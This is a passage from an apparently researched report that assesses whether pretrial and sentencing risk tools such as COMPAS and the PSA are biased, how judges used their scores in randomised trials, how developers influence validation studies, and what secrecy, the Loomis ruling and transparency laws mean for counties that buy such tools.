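- Allegheny County got a "Yes" for missed court dates because its scores were poorly calibrated by race. Kentucky got a "No", although its scores for missed court dates also worked differently by race.
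- Virginia got a "No", although its tool predicted significantly better for white people than for people of colour until the researchers grouped the scores into levels.
- Three of the "No" results for the PSA come from studies published under the name of APPR, which helps courts adopt it.

NAPSA defines bias as labelling a group as higher or lower risk than its outcomes justify. Unequal false positive rates like those in Broward would not count as bias under that definition. The list also leaves out COMPAS, partly because it is proprietary and has "various hidden factors", so its seller cannot use the 12 favourable results as evidence for it.

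An older study suggests that the pattern ProPublica found is not unique to COMPAS. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre examined the LSI-R, the predecessor of the LS/CMI, among 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men and 25% of the Hispanic men.

### Hispanic defendants

Most of these comparisons involve only Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) uses the Broward data to compare Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants on accuracy and fairness, and reports evidence that COMPAS has a disparate impact on Hispanic people. Melissa Hamilton, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey who had no part in the Minnesota study, points out that developers have often built risk tools using data mainly from white people, so the factors they chose may not predict as well in other groups.

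Other analyses of the same data reach opposite results for Hispanic defendants. In ProPublica's model, they were less likely than similar white defendants to get a medium or high score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Hispanic defendants' scores were 5% to 9% higher than those of similar people from all other groups. The two analyses use different comparison groups and methods, but that alone doesn't explain why their results are opposite. A group can score low on average and still get less accurate predictions, so ProPublica's result does not contradict Hamilton's.

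The sample of Hispanic defendants is also small, since only 1,064 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's main comparison were neither black nor white. The sheriff's office decided which race to record, and any Hispanic people it recorded as white would make the comparison less accurate. The Broward data are a reason to test COMPAS on Hispanic defendants elsewhere, but they are too limited to settle the question.

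### The price of equal results

Many researchers have argued that forcing a tool to produce more equal results makes it less accurate, which could mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge this. They trained their own models on ProPublica's data and required them to label equal shares of each group low risk, a standard called *demographic parity*. Chouldechova had left this standard out of her analysis because she found it hard to justify when predicting reoffending. In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's tests, accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by 30.93% for Black people and by 4.51% for everyone else. Requiring equal error rates gave similar results.

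They argue that this loss of accuracy is overstated because rearrest is a biased measure. If some Black defendants are rearrested only because the police watch them more closely, a model loses no useful accuracy when it stops predicting those arrests. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from such arrests. That would require measuring how much of the gap between 51% and 39% in Broward reflects policing and how much reflects conduct, and nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes.

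The results also depend on how lenient the adjusted model became. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use "false positive" in opposite senses in different parts of the article, but their explanation makes it fairly clear that the number of people wrongly labelled high risk fell from 90 to 3, while the number wrongly labelled low risk rose from 231 to 421. Demographic parity does not require a model to label almost nobody high risk. A court could get some of the same effect by raising the cutoff for everyone, so these figures don't isolate the effect of requiring demographic parity.

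The article also claims that models like COMPAS make the bias in their data worse, but the researchers tested ordinary regression models, not COMPAS. They call the Broward records COMPAS's training data, but ProPublica gathered those records after COMPAS had scored the defendants. Some amplification is likely whenever a model turns probabilities into labels. If a model used only group membership and labelled everyone with a probability above 50% high risk, it would give that label to everyone in a group with a base rate of 51% and to no one in a group with a base rate of 39%. Courts therefore have good reason to be wary of yes-or-no labels, even when the data are sound.

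Their most practical point comes from research on *model multiplicity*, the finding that several models can often predict almost equally well. When they do, a developer can look for one with smaller racial gaps before giving up any accuracy. Minnesota did roughly this with its pretrial tool after a 2023 validation found that it predicted less well for Black and Native American people. A committee compared three revised models. According to NAPSA, the one it chose predicted better than the old tool and showed no racial bias.

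## What happens when judges are given the scores

Choosing a model with smaller racial gaps helps defendants only if judges use its scores. The proponents' fourth and last claim is that judges will make better decisions when they see a score. A court can test this by giving judges the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and withholding it in the rest.

### The Dane County trial

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, the commissioner (the judicial officer who decides on bail there) received a printout of the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and the county's recommendation. The software blocked the printout in odd-numbered cases. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. In both groups, the commissioner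 had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from a prosecutor and a public defender.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. People received a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one, about three quarters of each group.

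Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with a printout and 69.9% of cases without one, when the commissioner could not have been following a recommendation. The printout raised agreement by only about 6 cases in every 100. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but on these figures decisions would have matched about that often without them.

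The changes went in both directions. When the recommendation was cash bail, commissioners required it in 52% of cases with a printout and 43% without. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they required cash in 11% of cases with a printout and 15% without.

These changes were improvements only if they reduced errors. Because of selective labels, the records show only one kind of error, a signature bond for someone who then misses court or has a new arrest. They don't show the other kind, cash bail for someone who would have attended court and had no new arrest on a signature bond. But random assignment makes it possible to estimate the *change* in this second error. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would do this on a signature bond. If one group has 1 percentage point more of them on signature bonds, it must have 1 point fewer on cash bail.

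The first-year counts show how this works for new criminal activity:

| Share of all cases | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The first kind of error fell by 1.1 points and the second by 0.7, so the total fell by about 1.7 points. By the same calculation, the total for missed court dates rose by 0.8 points. With groups of this size, chance could easily move either result by 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between defendants, which makes the estimates more precise. They found no significant change in error rates overall, for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. The first year's data therefore rule out a large improvement, though a small one remains possible.

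### Why better agreement didn't help

The full trial covered 30 months of cases, each with a two-year follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

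New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases where the judge received a PSA printout and 27% of cases where the judge did not. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They concluded that the PSA did no harm and "simply had no effect".

The researchers offer two likely explanations but are certain of neither. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across scores. The other is that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave under a signature bond but not under low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

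If that estimate is right, even a clear change in decisions would have a tiny effect. Among 1,000 people with a score of 5, the printout led judges to set cash bail for about 130 more. If bail would deter 5% of those 130, the county would prevent six or seven incidents, far too few for the trial to detect. A better tool would face the same limit unless it could identify the people whom bail would affect, who are not necessarily those at highest risk.

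This is a problem for the proponents' whole argument, because most research on these tools concerns how well they predict, on the assumption that better predictions lead to better results. In Dane County, that assumption may have failed because the judge's main choice, between cash bail and a signature bond, made so little difference. That small difference also counts against cash bail, whether or not a court uses a score.

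### Stricter judges in Utah

The same laboratory ran a larger trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from it. Utah judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They see the charges, the arresting officer's statement, whatever criminal history they choose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

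In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the commissioners, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the recommendations. The counts in the two studies give these shares of all cases:

| | Dane, no PSA | Dane, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail despite a recommendation of release | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
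| Release despite a stricter recommendation | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

"Release" here means only that the judge did not require cash. Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

The rise in release from 18% to 24% is clearly more than chance in a sample this large, and it could mean going home instead of staying in jail for the people affected. But Utah judges still rejected most recommendations of release. They set cash bail for about 72% of the people the PSA recommended releasing, compared with about 80% when they weren't given the PSA.

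The trial also recorded who was rearrested within two years. Across all four types of case, the rearrest rate was about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, and chance could account for about 1.5 points either way. The extra releases therefore did not cause a large rise in crime, but they may have caused a small one.

### What a needless bail is worth

Whether the PSA improved judges' decisions in Utah depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a rearrest. For every 1,000 defendants, the PSA led to about 53 fewer cash bails and, on the best estimate, 8 more people being rearrested. The PSA therefore improved decisions if a cash bail is more than 8 ÷ 53, or about 0.15, times as bad as a rearrest. Allowing for chance, that threshold could be as high as 0.43, or there may have been no extra rearrests, in which case the PSA was an improvement for anyone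 who thinks cash bail is at all bad.

A reader who thinks of bail as a few hundred dollars and a reader who thinks of it as three weeks in jail and a lost job could therefore accept the same numbers and reach opposite conclusions. This simple sum also treats every cash bail as equally bad. Imai and colleagues argue that it matters whether the bail achieved anything, and they divide defendants into four types:

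| Type | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

Cash bail helps only with the "preventable" type. It makes no difference for the "safe" and "hopeless" types, and it makes things worse for the "backlash" type. An ordinary risk score estimates only what would happen after release, so it ranks both the preventable and hopeless types as high risk, although bail would help with only the first. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would account for what would happen both after release and under bail, but they have not built one.

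Nobody can observe both columns for the same person, so the researchers never learn anyone's type. They can still estimate average results for the group, because they had all the information the judges had, including the officers' statements, and could compare similar people who received different decisions. They then let the reader choose how much weight to give the harm of imposing bail, the harm of a crime that happens despite bail, and the regret a judge should feel about bail that turned out to be needless.

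As the penalty assigned to cash bail rises, judges with the PSA do better under a wider range of the other values, as expected, since they used less bail. Adding a little regret generally widens the range further. With more regret, this effect weakens because the researchers' formula also raises the penalty for releasing someone whose crime bail would have prevented. The study therefore doesn't give officials a single answer on whether to adopt a tool. To give one, the researchers would have had to choose these values without saying so.

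Further trials could help. The laboratory had also agreed on plans with officials in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa, for two years of randomisation and two of follow-up. Danser and colleagues say they are investigating whether their explanations for the Dane County result hold elsewhere.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, before the PSA existed, Kentucky began requiring judges across the state to consider risk scores in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges sharply changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose, and over time judges drifted back towards their old habits.

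The law also made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that default. So even the initial change may be due as much to the new default as to the predictions, and Kentucky could have set a default based on the charge alone.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to help judges identify low-risk people they could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and the effect of the recommendations on sentences faded over the years, as in Kentucky.

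One reason was the defendant's youth. Young defendants tend to score high because age strongly affects the Virginia score, but judges considered them less to blame and often gave them lighter sentences than the tool implied. In a prediction study, that leniency would count as a mistake, but many people would consider it just, and the state had never told judges to stop.

The effect faded in both states, which is some reassurance to critics who fear that judges will defer to a computer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of such over-reliance in the research so far. In one laboratory experiment they describe, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

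### What the reviews found

Reviews of the wider research are a little more favourable to the tools. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when agencies adopted them. Imprisonment and other detention fell, with an odds ratio of 0.63, which would cut a detention rate of 50% to 39%. Reoffending also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.85, which would cut a reoffending rate of 30% to 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, but the fall in detention would be a considerable achievement if the tools had caused it.

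That is doubtful, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Dane County, for example, a study comparing jail time before and after the PSA could have credited the tool with the effects of other changes. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe a court rule that took effect ten months before the PSA arrived. It required earlier first hearings and cut the median wait from 64.5 hours to 47.7. The county also started sending text reminders of court dates and gave more people citations instead of arresting them. In the randomised trial, both groups benefited from these changes, and the PSA was found to make no difference to jail time.

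The same difficulty affects one of the foundation's favourite examples, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in June 2014. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* describes a study by MDRC, a research organisation, of more than 60,000 people. Money bail became less common and more people went home on a promise to return, without any increase in missed court dates or new crime.

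These are good results from a large sample, but the county also trained its judges, magistrates and court staff in the standards for release and detention and changed other policies. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) therefore refers to the effects of "PSA-related policy changes", not of the PSA. The Mecklenburg results show that a county can release more people safely while using the tool, but not whether it needed the tool to do so.

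### Differences between judges

Proponents say risk scores make judges more consistent as well as less biased, but few studies have measured the effect on consistency. A proper test would need many judges hearing similar cases, some with scores and some without. Researchers could then check whether the strictest and most lenient judges differed less in the cases with scores.

The most encouraging evidence that a tool giving everyone the same starting point makes decisions more consistent comes from the first year in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues report that the types and amounts of bail varied less in cases with a printout, and they call this effect "strong and statistically significant". But less variation across all cases does not necessarily mean more consistency. A court that set bail at $500 for everyone would have no variation but would treat very different people alike. This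 measure of variation does not appear in the 2024 summary of the full trial.

The published counts allow another rough test. Suppose someone picks a case at random, then a second case with the same recommendation. In Dane County, the chance that both received the same decision (cash or no cash) was 66% without the printout and 69% with it. In Utah, the chance fell from 70% to 65%. Utah judges had been quite consistent in one sense, since they set cash bail for nearly everyone. The PSA led them to release a few more of the people for whom it recommended release, so decisions within that group varied more.

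Two people with the same recommendation may differ in ways that justify different decisions, so this is not a pure measure of noise. But it does show that moving judges towards a recommendation doesn't necessarily make their decisions more uniform. If judges start out uniformly strict and only some respond to the tool, defendants' outcomes will depend more on which judge they get.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges in counties with a larger white population followed the new default more than judges elsewhere in the state. The same statewide rule and scores therefore affected defendants differently depending on where they were arrested.

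### Disparities by race and sex

In Kentucky, white defendants gained more from the reform because the judges who became more lenient tended to work in whiter counties. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the law led individual judges to treat people differently by race, but Black defendants in counties that ignored the law still didn't benefit from it, even if the reason was geographic.

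Albright also found that the same judge was more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. For example, suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and a judge who used to release 60 of each now releases 70 of the Black defendants and 80 of the white ones. Both groups are released more often, but a racial gap has appeared even though the tool recommended release for everyone.

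Overrides followed a similar pattern in Virginia. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, while the other characteristics that predicted departures (age, marital status and employment) were associated with lighter ones. The researchers suggest that judges' bias may explain this. The pattern may also reflect facts about the cases that are missing from the data, as with the two assault cases in Harris County. Either way, a score doesn't remove a judge's bias if the judge can decide when to ignore the score.

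Dane County's leaders adopted the PSA partly because they were worried about race. Campaigners had cited figures suggesting that Black people made up 48% of the jail population but only 5% or 6% of the county's residents. Without the printout, 77% of white and 73% of non-white defendants in the first-year counts received a signature bond, a gap of 4 points. With the printout, the gap was about 1 point. But chance could change the gap by about 8 points in a sample this small, and the full trial found no significant effect on racial fairness.

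The gap between men and women, by contrast, widened. Without the printout, 79% of women and 74% of men received a signature bond. With it, the figures were 84% and 72%. In their study of Dane County, Imai and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. The PSA doesn't use sex, so it can't have recommended this. If the effect is real, commissioners may have felt freer to be lenient to a woman with a low score than to a man with the same score. But the effect may also be due to chance, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference by sex in how the printout affected errors.

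A 2024 systematic review by Lawson and colleagues covered 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools' impact differs by race or ethnicity, but few of the studies were of high quality. The finding is reassuring to anyone who feared that scores would make racial disparities much worse, but it gives less support to proponents' claim that scores reduce them.

### Blaming the overrides

Supporters of the tools can reply to these weak results that a score can't improve decisions if judges ignore it or nobody trains them to use it. Arnold Ventures has said since 2019 that risk assessment helps when a court pairs it with the right policies, which implies something similar.

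Poor implementation does not convincingly explain the Dane County results. Greiner and colleagues describe the implementation there as strong. Officials at the hearings checked that every even-numbered case had its printout, and the researchers believe that nearly all cases followed the plan. Few of the judges who later reviewed bail looked at the printout, though, and one who did paid little attention to the violence flag because he didn't know how the PSA calculated it. More training could have fixed that, but the flag's poor record in Multnomah County suggests that the training would not have helped much.

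A better objection is that the trial may understate the effect of the PSA because the same commissioners decided both kinds of case. Someone who sees hundreds of printouts may start to apply the same reasoning to cases without one. Greiner and colleagues note that a commissioner who already knew a defendant's record could sometimes guess what the PSA would have reported. This would make decisions in the two groups more alike than they would otherwise be. But it can't explain why the PSA failed to reduce crime or missed court dates among people with a score of 5, because decisions in that group did change.

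Overrides are a weak explanation in Dane County too, because the PSA's recommendations on their own were harsher than the commissioners' decisions and showed no gain in accuracy. Many of the overrides spared people unnecessary bail. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless one puts great weight on preventing new crimes and missed court dates.

The reply is much stronger in Utah, where full compliance would have raised the share of people released without cash bail from 18% to about 65%. The judges' overrides there also don't look well chosen. About 14% of defendants given cash bail against a recommendation of release were rearrested within two years, compared with 16% to 17% of those released against a stricter recommendation. The comparison is rough, because some people given cash bail spent part of the two years in jail and had less opportunity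 to be arrested. Still, it suggests that the recommendations contained information about risk that the judges failed to use.

Even in Utah, it is unclear how much of the benefit would come from the scores. The local decision framework recommended release for about two thirds of defendants, and a written policy of releasing most people after a first review of the file could have a similar effect. The scores would add something only if they helped judges choose *which* people to release. A trial could test this by comparing the PSA with a lenient guideline that didn't use scores.

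Some overrides are also correct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that a minority of the judges they studied did better than the algorithm by overriding it. If a court compelled judges to follow the recommendations, it would lose these good overrides along with the bad ones. The decision framework would also become the actual bail policy, which would have meant more cash bail in Dane County and much less in Utah.

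## Who checks the claims

Few of the judges and county officials who use a risk tool could test it themselves. They depend on studies by other people, many of whom built the tool, sell it or are funded by the organisation behind it.

equivant sells both the tool and the test. In equivant's *Research, IRR, Norming, and Validation Studies*, an undated page, the company offers to measure agreement between assessors, update comparison groups and validate tools for local agencies. Its in-house team does this for COMPAS, but also for the Level of Service tools, the Ohio system, the PSA and Virginia's pretrial tool. So a county that wants to know whether the PSA works could hire a company that would gain if the county switched to COMPAS, and a county that uses COMPAS could hire the company that sold it. The studies may still be good, and equivant's statisticians know the COMPAS formula, which outside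 researchers don't. But a county should know about that interest when it reads the results.

Arnold Ventures gives the PSA away, so it doesn't lose sales when a study is unfavourable, though a foundation can become attached to a project it has promoted for years. It has funded much of the research on the PSA, including randomised trials whose results it can't have hoped for. Researchers on the Dane County trial were free to conclude that the PSA had no effect, which is a good sign that they were independent.

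Developers also help to write the standards. The CSG Justice Center's *Advancing Fairness and Transparency*, the national guidelines for tools used after conviction, credits developers among its contributors. Its advisory group included Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, two of the four people who wrote the HCR-20, a widely used violence assessment. Developers know a lot about the tools they build, and many members of the group were not developers, but a developer has little reason to favour a standard that their own tool would fail.

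### Do developers get better results?

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies by a tool's designers with studies by independent researchers. They pooled 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 30,165 people, and measured accuracy with the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [false positive rate ÷ (1 − false positive rate)]

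A ratio of 1 means that the tool is useless, and higher is better. The designers' studies had a ratio of 6.22 and the independent ones 3.08. If a tool wrongly flags 30% of the people who don't reoffend, a ratio of 3.08 means that it correctly flags about 57% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 about 73%. The tools were therefore not twice as accurate in the designers' studies, but the difference is still big for an agency deciding what to buy.

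Designers may report better results for their own tools than other researchers do because they train assessors better, follow the manual more closely, leave disappointing results unpublished, or test a tool on people much like those they built it on. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between assessors explained the gap, but many of the studies gave too little detail to tell.

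The finding is less secure than the two ratios suggest. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from the tools' designers. The gap was no longer statistically clear when the researchers grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk instead of high risk. The nine tools included the LSI-R but not COMPAS or the PSA, and none of the 11 LSI-R samples came from its designers.

The result on disclosure is much firmer. Of the 83 studies, 25 had an author who had designed or translated the tool, and this conflict of interest was not disclosed in any of the 25. Six of the 16 journals that published the studies asked authors to disclose such conflicts.

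Other researchers have tested the effect, with mixed results. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) found an average correlation between scores and reoffending of 0.37 in studies by the developers of three tools and 0.28 in independent studies. The developers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence, added unpublished studies, and reported no real difference. Singh and colleagues point out that the developers didn't support this with a statistical test.

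The Level of Service developers (Andrews, Bonta and colleagues, 2011) found that the length of the follow-up mattered as well as the researchers' allegiance to the tools. Average correlations rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s when a study had both a long follow-up and researchers with that allegiance. The developers deserve credit for publishing this.

*An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model* (Fazel, Hurton and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. It pooled seven estimates for tools that assess risk and treatment needs and got an AUC of 0.67. Without the four estimates from reviews by the tools' developers, the AUC was 0.64. The other three estimates were for different tools, so the drop may not be due to authorship alone. Seena Fazel, who worked on this review and the 2013 one, also helped develop OxRec, so he too has an interest in this market.

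Developers' studies probably give higher figures than independent ones, but nobody knows how much higher for a particular tool. For COMPAS and the PSA, an agency can only look for independent studies and give them more weight.

### What secrecy prevents

Outsiders can test how well a tool predicts even if its formula is secret. ProPublica's reporters tested COMPAS without knowing any of its weights, but they needed scores that a sheriff's office had already paid for and used.

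When a tool's formula is public, a county can test the tool before adopting it. Researchers can use past defendants' records to calculate what each would have scored, then compare the scores with what happened. NAPSA describes studies that did this for the PSA in Pierce and Thurston counties in Washington state. To do the same with COMPAS, a county would need the company's help and, for many of the inputs, answers to questions that nobody asked those defendants.

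Secrecy also makes a tool harder to repair. If a validation of the PSA finds that one factor works badly for one group, anyone can calculate what would happen without it, whereas only equivant can find the cause of the same problem in COMPAS.

The company treats the formula as a trade secret because a competitor could copy published weights for free. The PSA doesn't have this problem because a foundation paid for it. Publishing the weights might also help people tailor their answers to a questionnaire, although equivant says its checks detect lying. Neither reason would prevent the company from showing the weights to a defendant's lawyer under a confidentiality order.

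In a post on validation, equivant invites agencies that use COMPAS to "ask us anything" and offers a close look at how it validates its tools. But DeMichele and colleagues wrote in a 2018 study of the PSA that the company refuses to share the factors, the weights and even the "detailed validations" of COMPAS. NAPSA, which supports pretrial tools but recommends transparent, not-for-profit ones, quotes their complaint.

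### The *Loomis* case

Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still argued that the scores should affect the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

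Loomis argued on appeal that the scores had violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the secret formula, the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and they take sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and held that a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing "if used properly".

On secrecy, the court noted that the report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for Loomis, such as 12 previous arrests, and that he could have challenged any wrong answers. But he had no way of knowing how much the arrests had raised his score, so he could not tell whether they had been given an unreasonable weight.

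The argument about sex shows how little the court knew about COMPAS. Loomis said nobody outside the company knew how COMPAS used sex, while the state said the tool compared each person with others of the same sex. The court reasoned that men reoffend more than women, so taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate. That is a good argument for a tool that lowers women's scores. But if the state was right, COMPAS only ranks women against other women, which can raise their scores. The court may therefore have approved the use of sex for a reason that doesn't apply to COMPAS.

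Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining the tool and gave no reason.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This rules out the recommendation in Northpointe's white paper a year earlier that risk should inform the length of a sentence. Judges may still use the scores to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the scores are not the deciding factor. In practice, the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate,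 because a judge who decides that someone can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send them to prison.

The limits are also hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

Finally, the court required every presentence report with COMPAS scores to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

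- the company has used its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and renorming
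- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

### "More likely to stand up in court"

equivant ends its post on validation with a practical argument, that scientifically validated tools are "more likely to stand up in court". COMPAS did stand up in *Loomis*, but not because anyone had shown that it was valid in Wisconsin. The state's corrections department had chosen the tool in 2012, and four years later there was still no local validation.

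The evidence from other states conflicted. A New York study found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among prisoners there, and a 2010 study found that the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not. The court said it could not judge the science. It also didn't consider whether COMPAS would qualify as expert evidence at a trial, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. COMPAS remained in use because the court restricted how judges could use it. In Canada's *Ewert* case, by contrast, the legal question was whether anyone had checked the tools, and the lack of validation decided the outcome.

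*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the company equivant, covers little of this. It quotes the main holding, including the reference to "limitations and cautions", but doesn't list them. It does link to the full opinion.

### Laws on testing and openness

Some legislatures require risk-assessment tools to be validated. Ohio, for example, requires its corrections department to choose a single validated tool. Unless the law defines "validated" strictly, a vendor could cite one old study from another state. An Idaho sentencing law is more useful to a judge. According to the *Loomis* opinion, many presentence reports there must include current reoffending rates for people at low, moderate and high risk, so the judge can see how often people in each category reoffend.

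Idaho went further in 2019 with a law on pretrial tools. It lets the public inspect the data and records used to build and validate the tools, gives defendants the right to see how their own scores were calculated, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block such requests in criminal cases. The law would have met Loomis's main complaint if it covered sentencing as well as bail. California passed a law the same year requiring pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish information about them.

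The federal government has a similar duty for PATTERN, the tool that helps determine which federal prisoners can use credits towards early release. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to revalidate it every year, look for unjustified disparities between groups, and publish the results, whereas a private vendor could keep such results to itself. In its reviews, the department has found that PATTERN predicts reoffending well overall but overpredicts it for some minority groups.

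The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other systems that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk and must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. A checklist that a clerk adds up by hand may not qualify as AI, even if it greatly affects the person being scored.

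### Could advertising law help?

Companies in the United States may not make deceptive claims about their products, and the Federal Trade Commission has applied this rule to a claim about bias in software. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a Californian company, of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The agency also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed.

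IntelliVision settled with the FTC, which approved the final order by five votes to none. The company may not describe its face recognition as accurate or unbiased unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. The order lasts for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, and each violation could cost up to $51,744.

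equivant's statement that COMPAS supplies "an unbiased analysis of the information" is a similar sort of claim, but it would be harder to challenge. "Zero" bias is specific, whereas "unbiased" has several meanings, and equivant could cite Flores and colleagues in support of one of them. "Validated" would be harder still, since a single favourable study makes it true in some sense. A specific claim, such as the number of people in a sample, is easier to prove false.

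The IntelliVision order binds only that company. The software at issue was for home security, not courts, and the case was settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. A county cannot assume that a regulator has checked the claims in a vendor's brochure.

### What a buyer should ask to see

The Partnership on AI points out that validation always concerns a particular use in a particular context, so "Is it validated?" is too vague a question. Before accepting the word, an agency could ask for:

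1. *The outcome, the people and the dates.* A study of rearrest among parolees in 2008 provides little evidence about missed court dates today.
2. *Every validation study, with its authors and funders.* The agency should ask about unpublished studies too, and whether anyone independent of the developer has repeated the good results.
3. *A table of counts.* It should show how many people at each risk level did and didn't have the event. Singh and colleagues found the counts they needed in only 31 of 251 eligible studies. With them, an agency can work out the error rates itself and doesn't have to rely on an AUC.
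4. *Predicted rates beside actual ones,* for the whole sample and for each large group.
5. *Agreement between ordinary staff* who scored the same real cases, if the tool involves an interview or judgment.
6. *The full formula,* or at least a way for a defendant's lawyer to recalculate a score and see what raised it.
7. *A comparison with the alternatives.* The Partnership on AI argues that the best test is whether a tool improves on other possible reforms, not just on current practice. For missed court dates, one alternative is a text message reminder.
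8. *A contract that lets the agency publish its own validation,* whatever the result, and hire someone other than the vendor to do it.
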